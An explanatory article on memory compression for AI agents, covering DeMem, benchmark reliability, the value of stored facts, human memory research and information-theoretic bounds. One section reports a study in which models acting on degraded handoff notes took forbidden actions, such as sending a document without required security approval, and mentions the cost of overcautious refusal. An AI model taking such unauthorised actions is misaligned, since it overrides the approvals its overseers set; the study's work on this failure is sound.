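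McCallum's later algorithm, U-Tree, removed the one-step limit. It keeps its raw experiences in order and sorts them with a decision tree, adding a branch when a statistical test shows that the new distinction separates experiences with different future rewards. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum applied it to a simulated driver weaving through traffic on a four-lane highway. The simulation had over 21,000 possible situations and 2,500 sensor readings, and the driver sometimes had to remember three steps back. U-Tree used 143 states, compared with the roughly 16 billion needed to represent every sequence of three readings. It drove better than rules that an expert had spent two hours writing.

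A test based on predicting reward keeps more distinctions than the forgetting boundary requires. The best action is the same after $h_2$ and $h_4$, but it earns 1.0 in one case and 0.95 in the other, so a reward test would separate them with enough data.

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied such differences as state abstraction, which means grouping situations that an agent can treat alike. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types, following a 2006 survey by Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman. The strictest type merges situations only if every action has the same reward and consequences in both. The loosest requires only a shared best action, as the forgetting boundary does at $\epsilon=0$. Exact rules seldom apply where no two situations are quite alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman,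 2017) studies merging situations that are nearly equivalent, which a positive $\epsilon$ also allows here.

An agent that acts more than once has good reason to use a stricter type. Today, holding the release is a good response to both the crashing tests and the freeze. On Monday the freeze ends, but the tests may still crash. An agent that had kept only "hold the release" from its history would not know whether it could go ahead. This problem does not arise in Zou and colleagues' model, because the encoder goes back to the full history for each new query.

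### How DeMem decides what to separate

DeMem has to learn the rewards by trying actions. It starts with every case (a history together with its query) in one memory state and works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before.

DeMem first looks for conflicts. For each case and action, it records the average reward so far, with a margin of error that shrinks as it gathers more trials. It uses these figures to calculate the smallest loss that any shared action could plausibly cause for a given pair of cases. If even that loss is above the tolerance, DeMem marks the pair as certified to be in conflict. An unmarked pair may still conflict, since there may be too little data to show it.

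The conflicts form a graph, with a point for each case and a line between any two that must stay apart. Giving each case a memory state means colouring the points with $K$ colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding the fewest colours is a hard problem, so DeMem uses a quick approximate method. It takes the points in a suitable order and gives each one the first colour not already used by a neighbour. If this might need more than $K$ colours, DeMem ignores the mildest conflicts until the graph is simple enough.

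DeMem then keeps this grouping fixed for a round. In each state, it takes the action whose reward could plausibly be highest, so it tries uncertain actions as well as good ones. At the end of the round, it uses the new data to rebuild the graph and refine the grouping.

Zou and colleagues bound DeMem's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Over $T$ decisions with $A$ possible actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

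$$T\,\bar\epsilon+\sqrt{AKT}+A\,N\,B$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper estimate of the worst loss that DeMem's groupings cause, $N$ is the number of different cases, and $B$ is the number of times DeMem tries each action in each case. The paper also shows that every method with $K$ states must, on some problems, lose about $T\epsilon^*+\sqrt{AKT}$, where $\epsilon^*$ is the worst-case loss of the best possible grouping. DeMem is therefore close to optimal if its groupings are nearly as good as the best ones and the last term in its own bound is small.

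Neither condition is safe to assume. In the meeting example, no two cases conflict, so the graph has no lines and DeMem gives all three cases the same colour, even if more states are available. If the three cases are equally likely, it books an impossible day a third of the time, while two states would be enough to avoid every mistake. The last term can also be very large. For the four histories and three actions in the release example, a precision setting of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error require about 26,000 trials of each action after each history, but an agent in conversation with a user gets only one trial.

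For tests with language models, Zou and colleagues therefore use a looser version. The memory has up to ten states, each a slot that holds a short written summary. For each question, the system selects the slot whose text is closest in meaning, and a language model answers from that slot alone. To decide whether two cases conflict, the system answers both questions from several candidate slots and has two other models score the answers. If every slot that the cases could share makes at least one answer clearly worse, the system splits the slot, unless all ten are already in use.

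This version splits only about 2.4 times per conversation. Of the splits that Zou and colleagues checked against annotated evidence, 85% separated a real conflict, but the system missed 37% of real conflicts.

### Does similar wording predict shared evidence?

Most of the experiments use LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with 1,540 questions about their content. In one of them, Zou and colleagues measured how similar the relevant stretches of conversation were for each of 1,000 pairs of questions. They then put the evidence for both questions into one memory, cut it to the budget, and checked whether a model could still answer each question. The correlation between textual similarity and success was 0.103, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Given one pair that worked and one that did not, choosing the more similar pair would be right about 55% of the time, compared with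 50% for guessing.

That is a good reason to doubt memory systems that group text by similarity, but it supports the forgetting boundary only indirectly. The boundary concerns different histories under the same query, whereas this test checked whether combined evidence for different queries would fit in a limited space.

A second experiment gave each method the same character limit and measured how much of the annotated evidence it passed to the answering model. DeMem recovered 83%, compared with 66% for retrieval by similarity of meaning and 63% for retrieval by keywords. Selection with knowledge of the right evidence recovered 89%. The gap was largest on questions about time, where DeMem recovered 81% and retrieval by similarity of meaning recovered 54%. This is plausible, since a conversation may contain many similar passages about the same activity, only one of which concerns the date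 in question.

### What the benchmark scores support

Zou and colleagues tested DeMem against eight alternatives on LoCoMo with two small OpenAI models. The table shows the share of answers that two judge models accepted, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeMem | 0.911 ± 0.040 | 0.920 ± 0.038 |
| Mnemis, the next-best system | 0.888 ± 0.042 | 0.906 ± 0.039 |
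| Full conversation in context | 0.681 ± 0.053 | 0.763 ± 0.058 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.637 ± 0.115 | 0.693 ± 0.106 |

With GPT-4o-mini, DeMem's lead over the full conversation is 0.230, more than seven times its standard error if the runs were independent. A short, well-chosen memory clearly helped both models more than the whole conversation did, but they are far weaker than current models and may be worse at handling long inputs.

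DeMem leads Mnemis by 0.023, with a standard error of about 0.026, so five runs per system are too few to establish that DeMem is better. DeMem also came first on a second benchmark, LongMemEval, by 0.018 and 0.024. These small leads in the same direction are some evidence of a real advantage, but they all come from one test procedure.

The lead of 0.023 corresponds to about 35 questions, but Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) identifies errors in the reference answers to 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. *LazyMem* (2026) reports a similar rate, with 19 wrong reference answers among 314. Penfield Labs also tested GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge, with deliberately vague answers that were on the right topic but missed every detail. It accepted 63% of them.

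DeMem also had an advantage. Its test for conflicts scores trial answers against the benchmark's reference answers, so the reference answers influence how it organises its memory. When Zou and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of this feedback, DeMem's score dropped to 0.889, level with Mnemis. MemSkill is a fairer comparison because it also learns from feedback on its tasks. With a smaller open model, DeMem scored 0.490 and MemSkill 0.466.

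Results from other groups make the ranking look even less secure. *Mnemis* (2026), which introduced the runner-up, reports that it scored 0.939 with GPT-4.1-mini, higher than DeMem's 0.920. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a plain retrieval system that finds the 128 pieces of raw conversation most similar to the question and has a second model pick the 15 most relevant. It scored 0.891 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.937 with GPT-4.1-mini. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Zou and colleagues, because even the full conversation scored about 0.04 higher in the tests by Bao and colleagues, but that is much smaller than the difference of about 0.25 between the two groups' retrieval systems. Much of DeMem's lead over ordinary retrieval probably comes from comparing it with a weak retrieval system.

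Two other experiments test more directly whether it helps to organise memory around decisions. In an artificial task with known rewards, DeMem lost less than the methods that grouped cases by description, and its advantage grew as description became a worse guide to the right action. The task was designed to check that the method works where its assumptions hold, and the result confirms this. Zou and colleagues also replaced the selection step in two existing systems, leaving the stored text and answering model unchanged. Ordinary retrieval improved from 0.637 to 0.725, and a graph-based system called EMem-G from 0.737 to 0.799. These results are better evidence than the comparison with Mnemis because so little else changed, although the new selection step presumably relied on the same feedback.

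On an annotated part of LoCoMo, Zou and colleagues attributed an estimated 0.035 of the remaining loss to having too few states, 0.047 to selecting the wrong slot, and 0.024 to details missing from the right slot. The forgetting boundary governs only the first. Better slot selection would probably help this system more than extra slots.

The evidence that DeMem's groupings are close to the best possible is mixed. On artificial problems small enough to solve exactly, the quick colouring method had a loss 9% above the minimum with three states and 1% above it with five, and it matched the minimum with eight or ten. The figures reported for LoCoMo contradict each other. The reported average is 7.9 cases that all conflict with one another, which would need at least 7.9 colours on average, but the colouring reportedly used 4.8.

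### The encoder already knows the question

The theory's main limit is that it gives the encoder the complete history and the query, and counts only the state passed to the reader against the budget. Storage outside the context does not count. The encoder could therefore compute the best action itself and use the memory state only to indicate that action to the reader. As a result, an agent with three possible actions never needs more than three states for a given query, however long or varied its histories are.

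The theorem thus applies to selecting what to show a model once a question has arrived, which an agent with a complete archive must do every time it retrieves something. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) makes the same distinction between what an agent stores and what it allows to influence its next answer. It recommends keeping old observations in the archive but leaving them out of answers for which they are obsolete. Such a system loses nothing permanently, because a poor selection for one question does not affect the next.

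A writer that replaces the history before the query arrives cannot go back to it. The forgetting boundary still applies to this writer, but with plans in place of actions. Two histories can share a state without loss only if one plan is best for both across every query the agent may face. Far fewer histories meet this condition. The crashing tests and the release freeze could share a state when the question was whether to release today, but they need different answers to the question of why the release is late.

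## How does the best summary depend on the tasks the agent expects?

A writer that replaces the history before the query arrives has to bet on which requests will come. When a fact matters to only one kind of request, its value is the chance that the request comes, multiplied by what the reader would lose without the fact. Write $p$ for the probability of the request, $F$ for the fact and $\ell(F,a)$ for the loss from taking action $a$ when the fact is $F$. The value is

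$$V=p\,\Big(\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(F,a)]-\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \ell(F,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the expected loss from the best default, the single action that does best on average when the reader doesn't know the fact. The second is the loss that remains when the reader knows it, which is zero in the example below.

### Room for one fact

Suppose a travel assistant keeps a one-field profile of each user. The designer can use the field to record either whether the user is allergic to nuts or which seat the user prefers. One user in ten has the allergy. Ordering a dish with nuts for an allergic user has a loss of 100, and avoiding nuts for someone who could eat them has a loss of 1. Half of users prefer the aisle and half the window, and the wrong seat has a loss of 2. In the coming week, the probability that the user asks for a meal is 0.05, and the probability that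 they ask for a flight is 0.60.

Without the allergy note, a reader that always avoids nuts has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per meal, compared with 0.1 × 100 = 10 for one that ignores the possible allergy. Avoiding nuts is the better default, so the note is worth 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. A guess about the seat is wrong half the time and loses 1 on average, so the seat note is worth 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. The field should hold the seat note, which is worth 13 times as much, even though a mistake about the allergy is far more serious.

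That result depends on the reader's caution. A careless reader assumes no allergy unless the profile mentions one, so the allergy note has a realised value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This is higher than the ideal reader's 0.045 because the note also corrects the careless reader's bad default. Lin and colleagues give an extreme case in which the right answer is always zero, but the reader answers one unless its memory contains a zero. The stored zero is worth 1 to this reader and nothing to an ideal reader.

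The careless reader should still keep the seat, but by a small margin. For this reader, the two notes are equally valuable when the probability of a meal request is 0.06, since 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. One more meal request every hundred weeks would raise the probability to that level. For the careful reader, the notes would be equally valuable only at a probability of two-thirds.

A reader can also ask the user. If a question has a loss of 0.5, asking is better than avoiding nuts, and the allergy note is worth only 0.025. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested what a small language model does after it loses such a fact. They wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or a medication. With its full memory, the model recalled the facts 97% of the time. After the memory was compressed to a fifth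 of its size, the model recalled them at most 1% of the time, and in 99% of the failures it asked the user for the fact again. That failure is fairly harmless, but the test questions called for the missing fact directly. A request to book dinner would give the model less indication that a fact was missing.

A writer that has read the history can choose which fact to record, storing the allergy if the user has one and the seat otherwise. The careless reader then loses only when an allergic user wants a flight, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.06, compared with 0.5 when the field always holds the seat. This reader's assumption is now correct, because a note about the seat implies that there is no allergy. The rule needs three memory states (allergic, aisle and window) instead of two. It does not help the careful reader, whose loss is 0.045 with the seat alone.

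### Facts that depend on or duplicate each other

The value of a memory need not equal the sum of the values of its separate facts. In the three-project example, Quince's status and Rue's receipt were complements, since each made the other more useful.

Facts can also be substitutes. Suppose the history contains a second fact, that the user carries an adrenaline pen for a nut allergy. Either fact is enough to make the careless reader avoid nuts, so the two together are worth no more than one. If the probability of a meal request rises to 0.10, each allergy fact is worth 1.0 alone, and the seat fact is still worth 0.6. A writer that has room for two facts and scores each one separately will keep both allergy facts, for a total value of 1.0. One allergy fact and the seat fact together would be worth 1.6.

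Lin and colleagues show that scoring facts separately works if losses add up across facts and all facts take the same space. The writer should then keep the facts with the highest values, because swapping any of them for a rejected fact would lower the total value. If the facts differ in length, the writer has to compare combinations, since a long fact may take up the space of two short ones that are worth more together.

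Complements are easy to miss when one of them looks irrelevant. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) examines facts that an answer depends on but that share few words with the question. For example, the answer to a question about one customer's refund may depend on an old rule that a manager must approve large refunds. If the writer drops the rule, the refund details may lead the agent to the wrong action, and no later search can recover the rule from memory.

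### When the probabilities are uncertain

An agent may have only a rough idea of which requests to expect. Lin and colleagues describe a history of two independent fair bits, $A$ and $B$, and a memory that can store one of them. A later query asks for $A$ with probability $p$ and for $B$ otherwise. If the memory holds $A$, the reader has to guess $B$, so the expected loss is $(1-p)/2$. If it holds $B$, the expected loss is $p/2$. When the agent knows only that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected loss from keeping $A$ could be up to 0.3 lower or 0.3 higher than from keeping $B$. Lin and colleagues suggest reporting the value of each memory over the whole range, and point out that choosing between them requires a further commitment.

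Suppose the note records only whether both bits are 1, like the earlier note about Verbena. The reader is then wrong about each bit a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 1/4 for every value of $p$. A note of only $A$ or only $B$ could have an expected loss as high as 0.4, but if $p$ is really 0.8, the expected loss from a note of $A$ is only 0.1.

When the agent must choose between memories, different decision rules can favour different ones. Take the careless reader and a profile with a fixed field, and suppose the probability of a meal request could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

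| What the field holds | Loss at 0.01 | Loss at 0.10 | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Allergy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

One rule is to put a prior on the unknown probability and minimise the average loss. The losses here are linear in the request probability, so only the prior's mean matters. A uniform prior has a mean of 0.055, just below the crossover at 0.06, so it favours the seat. A designer who thinks the higher values are more likely would choose the allergy.

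Minimising the worst-case loss means keeping the allergy, which has a worst-case loss of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for keeping the seat. This rule needs no prior, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case may be, and the result depends on where the designer sets the end of the range. If the range stopped at 0.05, the same rule would mean keeping the seat.

The last rule in the table minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is a memory's loss minus the loss of the best available memory at the same request probability. Keeping the seat has a regret of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 if meal requests are common, and keeping the allergy has a regret of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if they are rare, so this rule favours the seat. Regret has the advantage of leaving out losses that no available memory could prevent. Its weakness is that the ranking of two memories can depend on a third. Suppose the writer could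 also use the flexible rule, which records the allergy if there is one and the seat otherwise, and which loses 0.06 throughout the range. The largest regret becomes 0.94 for the seat and 0.54 for the allergy. The ranking of the two fixed fields has reversed, although neither has changed. (The flexible rule is better than both over the whole range, so an agent that can use it has no dilemma.)

The case for decision loss assumed an agent that maximises expected utility, and weighting tasks by a prior is the only one of these rules that fits that assumption. Worst-case rules are easier to defend when a designer has no basis for a prior and some possible losses are severe. An agent could also keep the full record as a hedge, but this takes more storage.

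### When the agent's behaviour changes the requests

Users often react to what the agent does, but a task distribution describes requests that arrive regardless of the agent's actions. Lin and colleagues compare two agents, one that opens with action 0 and answers the next task with 0, and another that uses 1 for both. An evaluator who replays a fixed set of tasks, half of which have the answer 0, will find each agent wrong half the time.

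With live users, the opening action may affect which task comes next. In one environment, the answer after action 0 is always 0, while the answer after action 1 is 1 only a quarter of the time. The first agent is then never wrong, and the second is wrong three-quarters of the time. In another environment, these error rates are reversed. The replay gives the same scores in both environments, so it cannot show which agent is better.

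Tests on recorded conversations can mislead when a gap in the agent's memory would have changed what the user said next. Suppose a travel assistant forgets a user's allergy and the user stops trusting it with meals. The logs will then contain few meal requests, so the allergy note will look unimportant and the measured loss will fall. A fair comparison has to include the help the user no longer gets as part of the loss.

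### How human memory tracks need

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, who also cannot keep every memory equally available. Anderson and Milson (1989) proposed that human memory behaves as if it estimates each memory's need probability, the chance that the person needs it now. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, describe an ideal search that considers memories in decreasing order of need probability $p$. If considering a memory has a cost $C$ and a successful retrieval has a gain $G$, the search should stop when $C>pG$. The product $pG$ has the same form as the value of a fact, but Anderson and Schooler use a single $G$ for all memories, so the search order depends only on $p$.

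They tested the proposal by measuring how often the need for information recurs. Their data were two years of *New York Times* headlines, samples of parents' speech to children, and almost five years of Anderson's incoming email. For the headlines, they counted how often a word had appeared in the previous 100 days and checked whether it appeared on the next day. The probability that it did was almost exactly the share of those 100 days on which it had appeared.

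The need for an item also fell with the time since its last appearance, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the headlines, the odds of a word appearing were roughly proportional to $t^{-0.73}$, where $t$ is the number of days since its last appearance. The odds fell by about 40% whenever the gap doubled, whether from one day to two or from 30 days to 60. The exponents were $-0.77$ for speech and $-0.83$ for email. Hermann Ebbinghaus's measurements of how fast he forgot lists of nonsense syllables follow the same type of curve but decline much more slowly, with an exponent of $-0.126$. Anderson and Schooler argue that only the type of curve has to match, because the step from need to recall can change the exponent.

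The spacing of past uses also matters. Among words that had appeared twice, the chance of reappearing fell faster for those whose appearances were close together than for those whose appearances were far apart. People show a similar pattern in memory experiments when they study something twice. Anderson and Milson's model explains this by assuming that items differ in how much they are in demand and how quickly that demand changes. Mentions spread over months suggest a more lasting topic than a burst of mentions long ago.

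Anderson and Schooler think the environment shaped memory, but they acknowledge that the match between the two could be a coincidence. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) found similar patterns in larger data sets of tweets and Reddit comments, but none of the existing mathematical models of memory it tested predicted them well. A new model based on Anderson and Milson's did better. One of its most important variables was the span of time over which an item had occurred.

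### When recency is a poor guide

These findings give an agent a reason to favour recent and frequently used information when it knows little else. The file that a coding agent edited a minute ago is more likely to matter next than one it read yesterday. Recency works as a proxy for value if needs tend to recur soon, facts go out of date at similar rates, and mistakes cause similar losses.

Facts in an agent's history often go out of date at very different rates. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, contrast a user's profession, which may hold for years, with a meeting room that is irrelevant by the afternoon. Their memory system is modelled on scrub jays, birds that look for stored worms while they are fresh and for peanuts after the worms have rotted. It gives each memory a utility of

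$$U=V\exp\!\left(-\pi\,\frac{t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $V$ is the starting value, $t$ the memory's age, $\tau$ the period over which it should stay useful, and $\pi$ its perishability. When $t$ equals $\tau$, a stable fact with $\pi=0.05$ keeps 95% of its value, and a passing detail with $\pi=0.9$ keeps 41%. This formula is exponential, whereas the headlines followed a power curve, but the two are compatible because a mixture of items that fade exponentially at different rates can look like a power curve.

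On a benchmark of unseen delays, Bhandari and colleagues' system scored 0.108 on their measure of generalisation, while the other retrieval systems scored −0.022 or lower. Removing the separate decay rates cut the score by a factor of 5.7. But the system was worse than the others at consolidating facts, so the result supports separate rates mainly for questions about time.

Some old information also stays useful without anyone mentioning it again. *MemDecay* (2026) describes a method that protects system instructions and discards other text partly by age. In its short test conversations, with half the budget, the method recalled none of the 24 facts the user had stated in the opening turn. Another method, which keeps the text that has received the most attention from the model, recalled at least 11 of 24 in each setting. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six forgetting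 rules over 300 simulated runs. The rule with the best overall score was a hybrid that uses both age and importance and summarises related events.

Past frequency has a similar weakness. If the chance of a meal request is 5% each week, an agent has a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 weeks. An agent that saw none and estimates need by counting past requests would value the allergy note at zero. Any method that learns these values from data faces this problem.

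### Rare instructions with high stakes

A warning that the user gives once, early in a project, ranks low on both recency and frequency, but it can still be the most valuable sentence in the history. Lin and colleagues calculate a case with two facts. One comes up with probability 0.9 and a mistake about it has a loss of 1, while the other comes up with probability 0.1 and a mistake has a loss of 100. The memory has room for only one fact, and the agent has to look up the other in an archive, which fails half the time. Keeping the frequently used fact leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, while keeping the rare one leaves 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45.

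Current summaries often lose such instructions. In tests with three rules, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that on one of its test sets, no setting preserved more than 28.6% of the user's side constraints, which are instructions about how a task should proceed.

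A summary can also mention a constraint but word it so that the agent no longer follows it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied invented office tasks, such as sending a summary to a supplier before security has approved it. One model reviewed the full record and correctly identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff note, and a separate call to a model chose an action from the note without seeing the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. Sun and colleagues varied how the note was written, then recorded whether it still made the action conditional on approval and whether the last model chose a forbidden action.

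| How the note treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compressed it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The amount of damage to a note is a poor predictor of how much worse the resulting decision will be. Compression over several handoffs weakened the approval condition most often, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. The next model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

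Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and gave each to two versions of the acting model. Forbidden actions occurred in 85.2% of the runs. Restoring four details (the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could approve it, and a safe alternative) reduced this to zero. When they restored all the details except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%, but it was still zero when they left out any one of the others. In a separate test with newly written notes, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement reduced them to 73.4%. Most of the value for the immediate decision therefore came from a few words.

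A more careful reader needed those words much less. When Sun and colleagues told the acting model to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% of runs with the same damaged notes. Restoring the condition could therefore prevent them in at most 1.6% of the careful reader's runs, compared with 85.2% of the original reader's. The allergy example depended on the reader's default in the same way. But the notes remained damaged, so a less careful agent that received them later could still take forbidden actions.

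These percentages overstate the danger for ordinary work. Several of the notes came from prompts designed to put pressure on the condition, and the acting model had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as non-binding. Every task contained an unresolved condition, so the need probability was 1. If only one handoff in a hundred contains such a condition and a forbidden action has a loss of 100, leaving the approval to the next agent has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.608 × 100 ≈ 0.6 per handoff, about the value of the seat note. No task included an approval that had already been granted, so a model that refused every request would have had a perfect record on forbidden actions. A designer choosing between a more detailed memory and a more cautious reader also needs to know how often that caution would stop legitimate work.

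## What does it cost to summarise before the question is known?

Lin and colleagues use an example to show how much the timing of a query matters. An agent has learned eight independent facts, each equally likely to be a yes or a no, and a later query will be about one of them. A writer that sees the query first can look up the fact and record the answer in one bit. If the reader must never be wrong, a writer that has to finish before the query arrives needs eight bits, seven more than the first. Any two of the 256 possible histories differ on at least one fact, and the query may be about that fact, so they can't share a memory state.

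Compression is query-aware if the compressor has the query, as DeMem's encoder does, and query-agnostic otherwise. Most agents compress without the query even when they keep their whole history on disk, because rereading it for every query is expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) calculates the cost for a coding session of 800,000 tokens. With Claude Fable 5, a fresh summary of 100,000 tokens costs $8 to read the history and $5 to write the summary, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. A summary for one known question could be far shorter, which would remove most of the $5 and most of the wait, but reading the history would still cost $8 unless caching reduced it.

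### How much memory a given accuracy needs

Perfect accuracy is a strict standard, and an agent may be content with a reader that is usually right. A random access code is a short memory from which a reader can recover any single bit of a longer record with probability at least $p$. In the late 1990s, Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, studied such codes because quantum memory seemed to offer a way to squeeze a whole telephone directory into a few quantum bits and still look up any one number. For ordinary memory, they proved that a record of $n$ independent fair bits needs a memory of $m$ bits with

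$$m \ge (1-h(p))\,n, \qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

The proof bounds the information the memory carries about the record from above and below. A memory of $m$ bits can carry at most $m$ bits of information. A reader that is right about a particular bit with probability $p$ has at most $h(p)$ bits of uncertainty left about it. Because the writer did not know which bit would be queried, this must hold for all $n$ bits, so the uncertainty left about the whole record is at most $n\,h(p)$. Without the memory, the uncertainty was $n$ bits. The memory must therefore carry at least $n-n\,h(p)$ bits of information about the record, so $m \ge n-n\,h(p)$.

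For a record of 1,000 bits, the bound gives these figures:

| Chance that the reader is right | Smallest possible memory |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 bits |
| 75% | 189 bits |
| 90% | 531 bits |
| 99% | 919 bits |
| 100% | 1,000 bits |

The reader answers only one question, but the memory must cover all 1,000 possible questions, so the storage requirements add up. If the writer knew the question in advance, it would need to store only one bit for the reader to answer perfectly.

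Nayak later proved the same bound for quantum memories in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes*, so using one does not help with long records. The bound also holds when the reader learns every later bit of the record before it answers.

### What to do with half the space

Suppose the memory has room for half as many bits as the record. If it keeps half of the bits exactly, the reader is right about those and has to guess the others, so it is wrong on 25% of random queries. A better code reduces the error rate to about 11%, the value of $p$ at which the binary entropy $h(p)$ equals one half.

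A smaller case, with a record of three fair bits and a memory of one, shows how a code can beat exact copying. If the memory holds the first bit, the reader is wrong a third of the time. If it holds the majority value, the reader can answer every query with that value and is wrong only when the query picks a bit that disagrees with the other two, which happens a quarter of the time.

For longer records, the writer and reader agree on a list of sample records, chosen so that every record closely resembles one of them, and the writer stores the number of the nearest sample. Ambainis and colleagues add random shuffling so that every bit is equally protected from error. Their construction needs about $7\log_2 n$ bits more than the bound, or 70 bits for a record of 1,000, so about 600 bits are enough for 90% accuracy. For very short records, accuracy falls further below the bound. Any one-bit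 memory of a two-bit record has an average error of at least 25%, although the bound would allow 11%.

These codes are a poor model for a written summary. Finding the nearest sample on an enormous list is hard, and a language model may not be able to decode the result. The reader also can't tell which of the decoded facts are wrong, whereas a reader with an exact copy of half the record knows which half it lacks, which is useful if it can ask the user. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a question to the user has a loss of 0.2. The reader with the exact half asks whenever it lacks the fact, so its expected loss is 0.1. The reader with the code can't tell when to ask, and its expected loss is 0.11.

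Real histories are also more predictable than fair coin tosses, so they can be stored in fewer bits. For example, an exact log of 1,000 independent tests with a 90% pass rate takes about 469 bits on average, compared with 1,000 bits for the same number of fair coin tosses.

### Is the price the entropy of the query?

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) argue in *What to Keep, What to Forget* that, in general, a writer that does not know the query must spread its budget of $B$ bits over all the queries that might come. The entropy of the query, $H(Q)$, is what they call "the precise price of not knowing the query", and it leaves roughly $B-H(Q)$ bits for the query that does come.

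The eight facts are a counterexample to the formula. Eight equally likely queries have an entropy of three bits, but not knowing the query in advance requires seven extra bits. With a budget of four bits, the formula leaves one bit for the query, which should be enough for a perfect answer. But four bits are only half of the record, so the random-access bound implies that the reader will be wrong at least 11% of the time. The discrepancy grows with the record. For 1,000 facts, the entropy of the query is about 10 bits, but not knowing it requires 999 extra bits.

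$H(Q)$ can also be far too high. Lin and colleagues point out that extra names for the same query don't change what a summary must store. If users have a million equally likely ways to ask for a single one-bit fact, the entropy of the query is about 20 bits, but summarising before the question is known takes no extra bits, because the same bit answers every version.

$H(Q)$ measures the number of bits needed to name the question. If the reader could send its question to someone who still had the history, three bits would be enough to ask about one of eight facts, and one bit would be enough to answer. An agent that has discarded its history can't do this, so its memory must distinguish any two histories that give different answers to some question. The eight facts have 256 possible lists of answers, which require eight bits, while the million ways of asking about one fact have only two possible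 lists, which require one bit.

Colaco and Lahjouji also derive a lower bound on the chance of error, $P_e$. If $Y$ is now the correct answer and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible answers, it is

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

This bound rests on Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guess can be right given the uncertainty that remains, and it survives. A memory of $B$ bits can remove at most $B$ bits of uncertainty about the answer, no matter when the writer wrote it. If the query asks for a random 256-bit key and the memory has 100 bits, the reader must fail at least 61% of the time. (In fact it will almost always fail, so the bound is valid but loose.)

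However, the bound is the same whether or not the writer knows the query, so it cannot measure the difference that knowing the query makes. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because their answers have at most one bit of entropy and the right-hand side is therefore never above zero. The random-access bound is stronger because its proof applies the same kind of reasoning to every possible question and adds up the results.

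### Questions that need the whole record

The study of communication provides the right general measure of the budget. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest memory that can answer a set of queries within a given error is exactly as large as the shortest message that solves a matching two-person problem, in which one person sends a single message based on the history and the other must use it to answer a question that only they hold. The proof is short because the sender does the same job as the memory's writer and the receiver the same job as its reader. With this result, researchers can apply decades of work on communication to agent memory.

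One example is an agent that scans a software project and notes which outside packages it depends on. Later the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. An agent that had seen the list first could have stored a single yes or no. Without the list, it must be able to answer for any package, so its memory must encode the full set of dependencies. If the project uses 300 of 3 million published packages, that takes about 4,400 bits.

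An approximate record can take more space than an exact one when false alarms must be rare. A Bloom filter is a compact table that always recognises the items in a set but sometimes accepts an item that is not in it. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per package, a filter for 300 packages takes about 2,900 bits. But if the user's list has 1,000 flawed packages and the project uses none of them, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Reducing the chance of any false alarm across the whole list to 1% takes about 7,200 bits, which is more than the exact set needs.

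Tirmazi and colleagues also compare methods that can only keep or drop existing items with methods that can write anything. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a ten-bit name, and the question is which of them the agent has seen. A method that can write anything can record a yes or no for each possible item, which always takes 1,024 bits. A method that keeps items whole needs ten bits for each item seen, so it may need as many as 10,240.

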